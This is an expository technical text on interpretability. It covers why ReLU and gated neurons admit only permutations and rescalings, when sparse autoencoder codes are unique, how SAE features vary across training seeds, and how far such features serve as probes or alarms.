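Lee and Kondor reply to the objection that fixing a network does not make its coordinates part of the information it represents. If a property can be read from one coordinate in this network but only from a combination of coordinates in an equivalent one, "stored in one coordinate" describes the network's format. An engineer who wants to edit the network may need to know exactly that, but it is not a reason to expect the same coordinate to store the property in the next training run.

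Thresholds, lengths and directions from one network need alignment before anyone uses them in another. For instance, a company that retrains a monitored model cannot assume that an alarm set at a probe score of 0.5 still flags the same texts. It has to translate the probe to the new model and then check the threshold on labelled examples.

Aligning two networks does not establish what a direction in their hidden states represents. If true statements in the training examples were usually longer than false ones, a probe for truth might detect length instead, and it could transfer perfectly to a second network that represents length the same way. To tell the two apart, researchers need labelled statements in which truth and length vary independently.

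## Neurons and sparse autoencoder features

An invertible matrix can mix the coordinates of a language model's last hidden state without changing any prediction, but it usually cannot mix the model's neurons. A neuron is a unit in one of the model's MLP blocks. It takes a weighted sum of the block's input, applies a fixed nonlinear function to that sum, and passes the result, called its activation, to the next set of weights. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, rotating the neurons changes what the model computes.

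### Why a rotation changes the output

The ReLU function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose an input gives two ReLU neurons the weighted sums 3 and 4, and the next layer computes 2*a*₁ + 5*a*₂ from their activations. In each row below, we change the neurons' incoming weights and adjust the outgoing weights to compensate:

| Change | Weighted sums | Activations | Outgoing weights | Output |
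|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (2, 5) | 26 |
| First neuron × 10, its outgoing weight ÷ 10 | (30, 4) | (30, 4) | (0.2, 5) | 26 |
| Neurons swapped | (4, 3) | (4, 3) | (5, 2) | 26 |
| First neuron's sign reversed | (−3, 4) | (0, 4) | (−2, 5) | 20 |
| Rotation (0.6*u*₁ − 0.8*u*₂, 0.8*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂) | (−1.4, 4.8) | (0, 4.8) | (−2.8, 4.6) | 22.1 |

Without the ReLU, every row would give 26. The last two changes fail because they make a sum negative, and the ReLU then sets it to zero.

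No choice of outgoing weights can compensate for the rotation. For the next layer to undo a matrix *M*, some matrix *N* must satisfy *M* ReLU(*u*) = ReLU(*Nu*) for all weighted sums *u*. If every entry of *u* is negative, the left side is 0, so *N* cannot have a negative entry. If every entry of *u* is positive, the equation becomes *Mu* = *Nu*, so *M* = *N*. If a row of *M* had two positive entries, *a* and *b*, setting the matching entries of *u* to 1 and −1 and the rest to 0 would give *a* on the left but *a* − *b* or 0 on the right. Each row of *M* therefore has exactly one non-zero entry, which is positive.

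So the neurons of a ReLU layer can change only their order and their units. Each neuron keeps its zero, its sign and the ratio between any two of its activations. (Two networks can also agree in less interesting ways, for instance if one of them splits a neuron into two copies that share its outgoing weight.)

Many current language models, including the Llama and Qwen models discussed below, use gated neurons instead. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums, *g* and *u*, and its activation is SiLU(*g*) × *u*, where SiLU(*g*) = *g*/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). If *g* is 2 and *u* is 3, the activation is 5.28. Multiplying the weights behind *u* by −10 changes the activation to −52.8, and dividing the outgoing weights by −10 restores the output. Both the sign and the unit of a gated neuron's activation are therefore arbitrary. The scale of *g* is fixed, however, because doubling *g* changes SiLU(*g*) by a factor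 that depends on *g*, and no constant factor can compensate for this on every input. For example, doubling *g* from 2 to 4 raises SiLU(*g*) from 1.76 to 3.93, which is more than double.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the hidden state. Multiplying the activation by a nonzero constant and dividing the vector by the same constant leaves their product unchanged.

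### What individual neurons represent

The symmetry argument makes neurons natural units to study, but it doesn't show that each neuron represents a single concept. For years most researchers doubted that each one did, because many neurons seemed polysemantic, responding to unrelated things such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

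In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata disputes this. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neuron poles (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation) had one main job, 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Reversing the sign of a gated neuron only swaps its two poles. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, using older models and tools, found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata says the 90 per cent figure is rough because it depends on how many weak activations the auditor counts and on what qualifies as one job. For example, the weak activations of a neuron for the Titanic include stories about other voyages.

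*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This does not mean that 99 per cent of neurons have one meaning. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but not if judged by its output.

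Other recent work measures how many neurons matter at a time. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the expert blocks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent to 21.5 per cent as models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so a person reading its circuit would have far more neurons to interpret.

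If "weakest" refers to the activation alone, these counts also depend on arbitrary units. In the table above, the first neuron is weaker than the second in the original network but stronger after rescaling, even though it adds 6 to the output in both networks. Multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's outgoing vector would remove this dependence.

### Writing activations as a few directions

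Superposition led researchers to look for concepts in directions that combine many neurons. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which approximates an activation vector *x* as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*_K*d*_K, with at most *k* of the weights non-zero.

A feature consists of a direction *d*ᵢ and its weight *z*ᵢ, which is called the feature's activation. An encoder computes the weights, usually by keeping the *k* largest of *K* candidates (TopK), and training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction. The experiments in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) use a 768-dimensional *x* and a dictionary of 4,096 directions, 40 of which are active at a time. Researchers now dispute whether such features are needed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse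 in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

### An activation of 8

A feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 8 adds (4.8, 6.4) to the reconstruction. A feature with direction (6, 8) and activation 0.8 adds the same amount. The reconstruction therefore gives no reason to prefer either version, so researchers usually fix every direction's length at 1.

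Fixing the length of the directions affects training. Some SAEs encourage sparsity by penalising the sum of the activations. Without a fixed length, training could lower this penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller, without changing the reconstruction. In a TopK encoder, the units of the activations affect which candidates are among the *k* largest.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, say that giving feature directions unit length makes activations directly comparable across features and runs. Activations are comparable as lengths, since a feature with activation 8 adds a vector of length 8, but they don't measure how much of a concept the text contains. If a rain feature has activation 8 and a snow feature has activation 4, the text need not be twice as much about rain. The rain feature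 need not even have the larger effect on the output, because later layers may amplify the snow direction more.

Length in turn depends on the coordinates of the hidden states, which a model's predictions do not determine. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, show that changing these coordinates can also change which features an SAE learns. Stretching only one direction by a factor of 100 multiplies the squared error along it by 10,000, so the SAE concentrates on that direction.

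They tested this on artificial data that combined two of 16 known directions at a time. When they trained the SAE in the coordinates where the data were sparse, the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions was 0.84. When they stretched those coordinates by factors of up to 100 before training, the similarity fell to about 0.5, although both versions contained the same information. An existing SAE can be converted exactly from one set of coordinates to the other, but a new SAE trained in the other coordinates may find different features.

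### When a sparse code is unique

Even with a fixed dictionary and fixed lengths, one vector can have several sparse codes. Take four unit directions in a plane:

*d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (0, 1), *d*₃ = (2, 1)/√5, *d*₄ = (1, 2)/√5.

If two features may be active, the vector (4, 5) can be written exactly as 4*d*₁ + 5*d*₂ or as 2.24*d*₃ + 4.47*d*₄. These two codes share no active features.

If two different codes *z* and *z*′ produce the same vector, then *D*(*z* − *z*′) = 0, where *D* is the matrix of directions. Each code has at most *k* non-zero entries, so *z* − *z*′ has at most 2*k*. Codes are therefore unique if every set of 2*k* directions is linearly independent.

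Low coherence guarantees this. The coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two of its directions, and a standard result is that codes with up to *k* active features are unique if (2*k* − 1)μ is less than 1. For 40 active features, μ would have to be below 0.013. But any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions include a pair with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.033, so no dictionary of this size can meet the condition. Even a coherence of 0.033 would guarantee uniqueness only up to 15 active features.

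The restricted isometry property is less demanding. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖*z*‖² ≤ ‖*Dz*‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖*z*‖²

for every *z* with at most 2*k* non-zero entries. If δ is below 1, *Dz* can be zero only when *z* is zero, so codes are unique. Unfortunately, checking this for 40 active features would mean examining every set of 80 directions, and there are about 10¹⁷⁰ of them.

### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

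Nelson and colleagues use an example like the one with four directions to prove an impossibility theorem. They construct a dictionary for which any continuous encoder can be replaced by another that gives the same reconstructions but activates different features on some inputs. This holds if the encoder uses at least two features at a time and some reconstruction involves the ambiguous plane. Two training runs could therefore learn identical dictionaries but have encoders that activate different features on the same input.

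The theorem proves that this is possible, but not that it happens in trained SAEs. All the directions in the constructed dictionary lie in a *k*-dimensional subspace, so with *k* = 40 it could represent only 40 dimensions of a 768-dimensional space. The theorem also allows the rival encoder to be any continuous function, while real SAE encoders are nearly linear apart from the final selection.

Nelson and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the dictionaries and codes of two SAEs match except for order and sign, with an error that shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. This holds if both SAEs satisfy their approximate restricted isometry property, features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, and the activations within each combination vary in every direction. The property applies only to sets of features that are active in at least one of two actual inputs,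 so it can be estimated from data. While formalising the proof with help from GPT-6 Astra, they found that their original assumption about varied activations was too weak, and replaced it.

They used the theory to modify the standard TopK SAE in three steps. The first allows negative activations, so that a concept and its opposite can share one direction. The second penalises violations of the isometry condition, and the third gives the encoder five steps instead of one. For each version, they trained several SAEs on the small language model Pythia-160M with different random seeds:

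| Version | Reconstruction error | Cosine similarity of matched directions | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative activations | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| And isometry penalty (iSAE) | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| And five-step encoder (iSAE-ME) | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. An overlap of 0.40 means two runs share roughly 23 of their 40 active features, and 0.63 means they share about 31. The standard SAE's directions are thus fairly similar across runs, but its codes are much less similar.

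Most of the improvement came from allowing negative activations. The isometry penalty, the part closest to the theorem, reduced the overlap on Pythia but raised it from 0.52 to 0.59 on the image model DINOv2. On artificial data made from random directions, the full version reached an overlap of 0.997 with almost no reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining gap on real activations mainly to imperfect training. Another possibility is that real activations are not sums of 40 directions from any dictionary of 4,096, in which case the reconstruction error could not approach zero and the theorem would guarantee little.

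### Training the same autoencoder again

Concern about SAEs' dependence on random seeds grew after Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose published *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* in 2025. According to Lim and colleagues, two SAEs in that study, trained on Llama 3 8B from different starting weights, shared only about 30 per cent of their features. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs with an activation penalty. The overlap fell as more features were active at once and rose with longer training.

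Song, Muhamed and colleagues were more optimistic in a position paper the same year, which urged researchers to prioritize consistency. They argued, as Nelson and colleagues recount, that TopK dictionaries are stable when one matches their directions by cosine similarity. They also found that frequently active features were the most consistent.

The choice of measure can easily produce such a disagreement. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. They matched features one to one, once by their encoder weights and once by their decoder directions. A feature has a counterpart if both matchings pick the same partner. It counts as shared only if both cosine similarities also exceed 0.7. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, they found:

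| Training tokens | Counterpart, BatchTopK | Shared, BatchTopK | Shared, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that selects the largest activations across a batch of inputs. In the same pair of SAEs, 67 per cent of features match by one criterion and 2 per cent by the other, stricter one. The stricter criterion is more informative about meaning. In one loosely matched pair of features, automatic descriptions linked one feature to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

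Reconstruction was already close to the reference with 5 million tokens, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found reproducible features. These figures do not measure agreement between seeds, and they may overstate it. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs, which is very unlikely among thousands of features unless both runs started from the same random weights.

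Lim and colleagues trained three SAEs with different seeds at each of three sparsity levels. The SAEs had 8,192 features and were trained on the small model Pythia-70M, using a billion tokens. They called a feature stable if both other runs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 64 per cent of features were stable with 64 active at a time, 56 per cent with 128, and 3 per cent with 256. With 256, most features never fired, but only about 16 per cent of those that did were stable.

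These percentages are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30 per cent. Lim and colleagues ignored the encoder weights and let several features match the same partner, both of which make matching easier. All their runs also saw the data in the same order.

Their main finding is that crowded features recur more often across runs than isolated ones, the opposite of what they had expected. They measured crowding as the average cosine similarity between a feature's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowding alone predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.61 for how often a feature fires. This is compatible with the coherence condition, which favours directions that are far apart, because that condition is about whether a known dictionary gives unique codes, not which directions training will find. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded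 regions hold important concepts to which every run devotes many features.

### Subspaces that recur when features do not

Two SAEs could learn groups of features that differ individually but span the same space. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another learns (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). If both features in a run can be active together and take either sign, the vector (5, 5) has activations (5, 5) in the first run and (7, −1) in the second. Both activations differ between the runs, but the plane and the total vector within it are the same, as with two rotated solutions of factor analysis.

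Gerasimov and colleagues reported such a pattern in 2026. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary, features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and they cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds. This recurrence is informative only because the subspaces are low-dimensional. A dictionary of 4,096 directions normally spans all 768 dimensions, so two complete dictionaries would span the same space even if they had nothing else in common.

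If this is right, an interpreter can treat the group as the unit and report the sum of the vectors its features contribute, which does not depend on how a run divides the subspace. But a subspace has no preferred axes to name. A recurring plane might contain two separate concepts or one concept that varies in two dimensions, and we cannot tell which from its recurrence.

Shared subspaces could also make stable features look more stable than they are, because a crowded region contains many directions that might pass the 0.7 threshold by accident. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing when matched features fire. With 64 or 128 active features, the median correlation between the activations of a stable feature and its best match was 0.90, but at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The correlation was highest in the most crowded regions, where accidental matches should be most common.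 This is good evidence that the matched stable features are the same features, and it doesn't contradict Gerasimov and colleagues, whose finding concerns the unstable ones. But correlation doesn't depend on units, so two matched features could fire on the same tokens and still have systematically different activations.

### Which uses depend on the values

How much of this instability matters depends on what researchers do with a feature:

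| Use | What must stay the same |
|---|---|
| Collect the texts on which a feature fires | Whether it is on or off, in one SAE |
| Remove a feature and observe the model's behaviour | Its activation times its direction, in one SAE |
| Raise an alarm when a feature exceeds 8 | Its unit, in one SAE |
| Use the same alarm after retraining the SAE | The feature and its unit, in both SAEs |
| Compare the strength of two concepts | A common unit for both concepts, which unit length does not provide |

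Someone using one saved SAE can do the first three without worrying about seeds. Single neurons can be used the same way. Shone and Dunlap found that their selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

In a TopK SAE with 40 active features, a feature is off whenever 40 others have larger activations, so it could be off in a long and varied passage even though its concept is present. Whether a feature is on also varies between training runs, as the overlap of 0.40 on Pythia shows. A claim that a model "uses" a feature on some text therefore needs a second training run, even if the claim involves no numerical value.

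A high activation may also capture only part of a concept. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee et al., 2025) tested SAEs on sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most features responded to only one of these concepts, but each concept was spread over many features, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them to reach its full accuracy. The SAEs had recovered the concepts up to a linear map, but not up to order and sign. Increasing the best single feature for one concept often changed other concepts too. An alarm for a concept should therefore usually combine several features, with weights and a threshold fitted to labelled examples.
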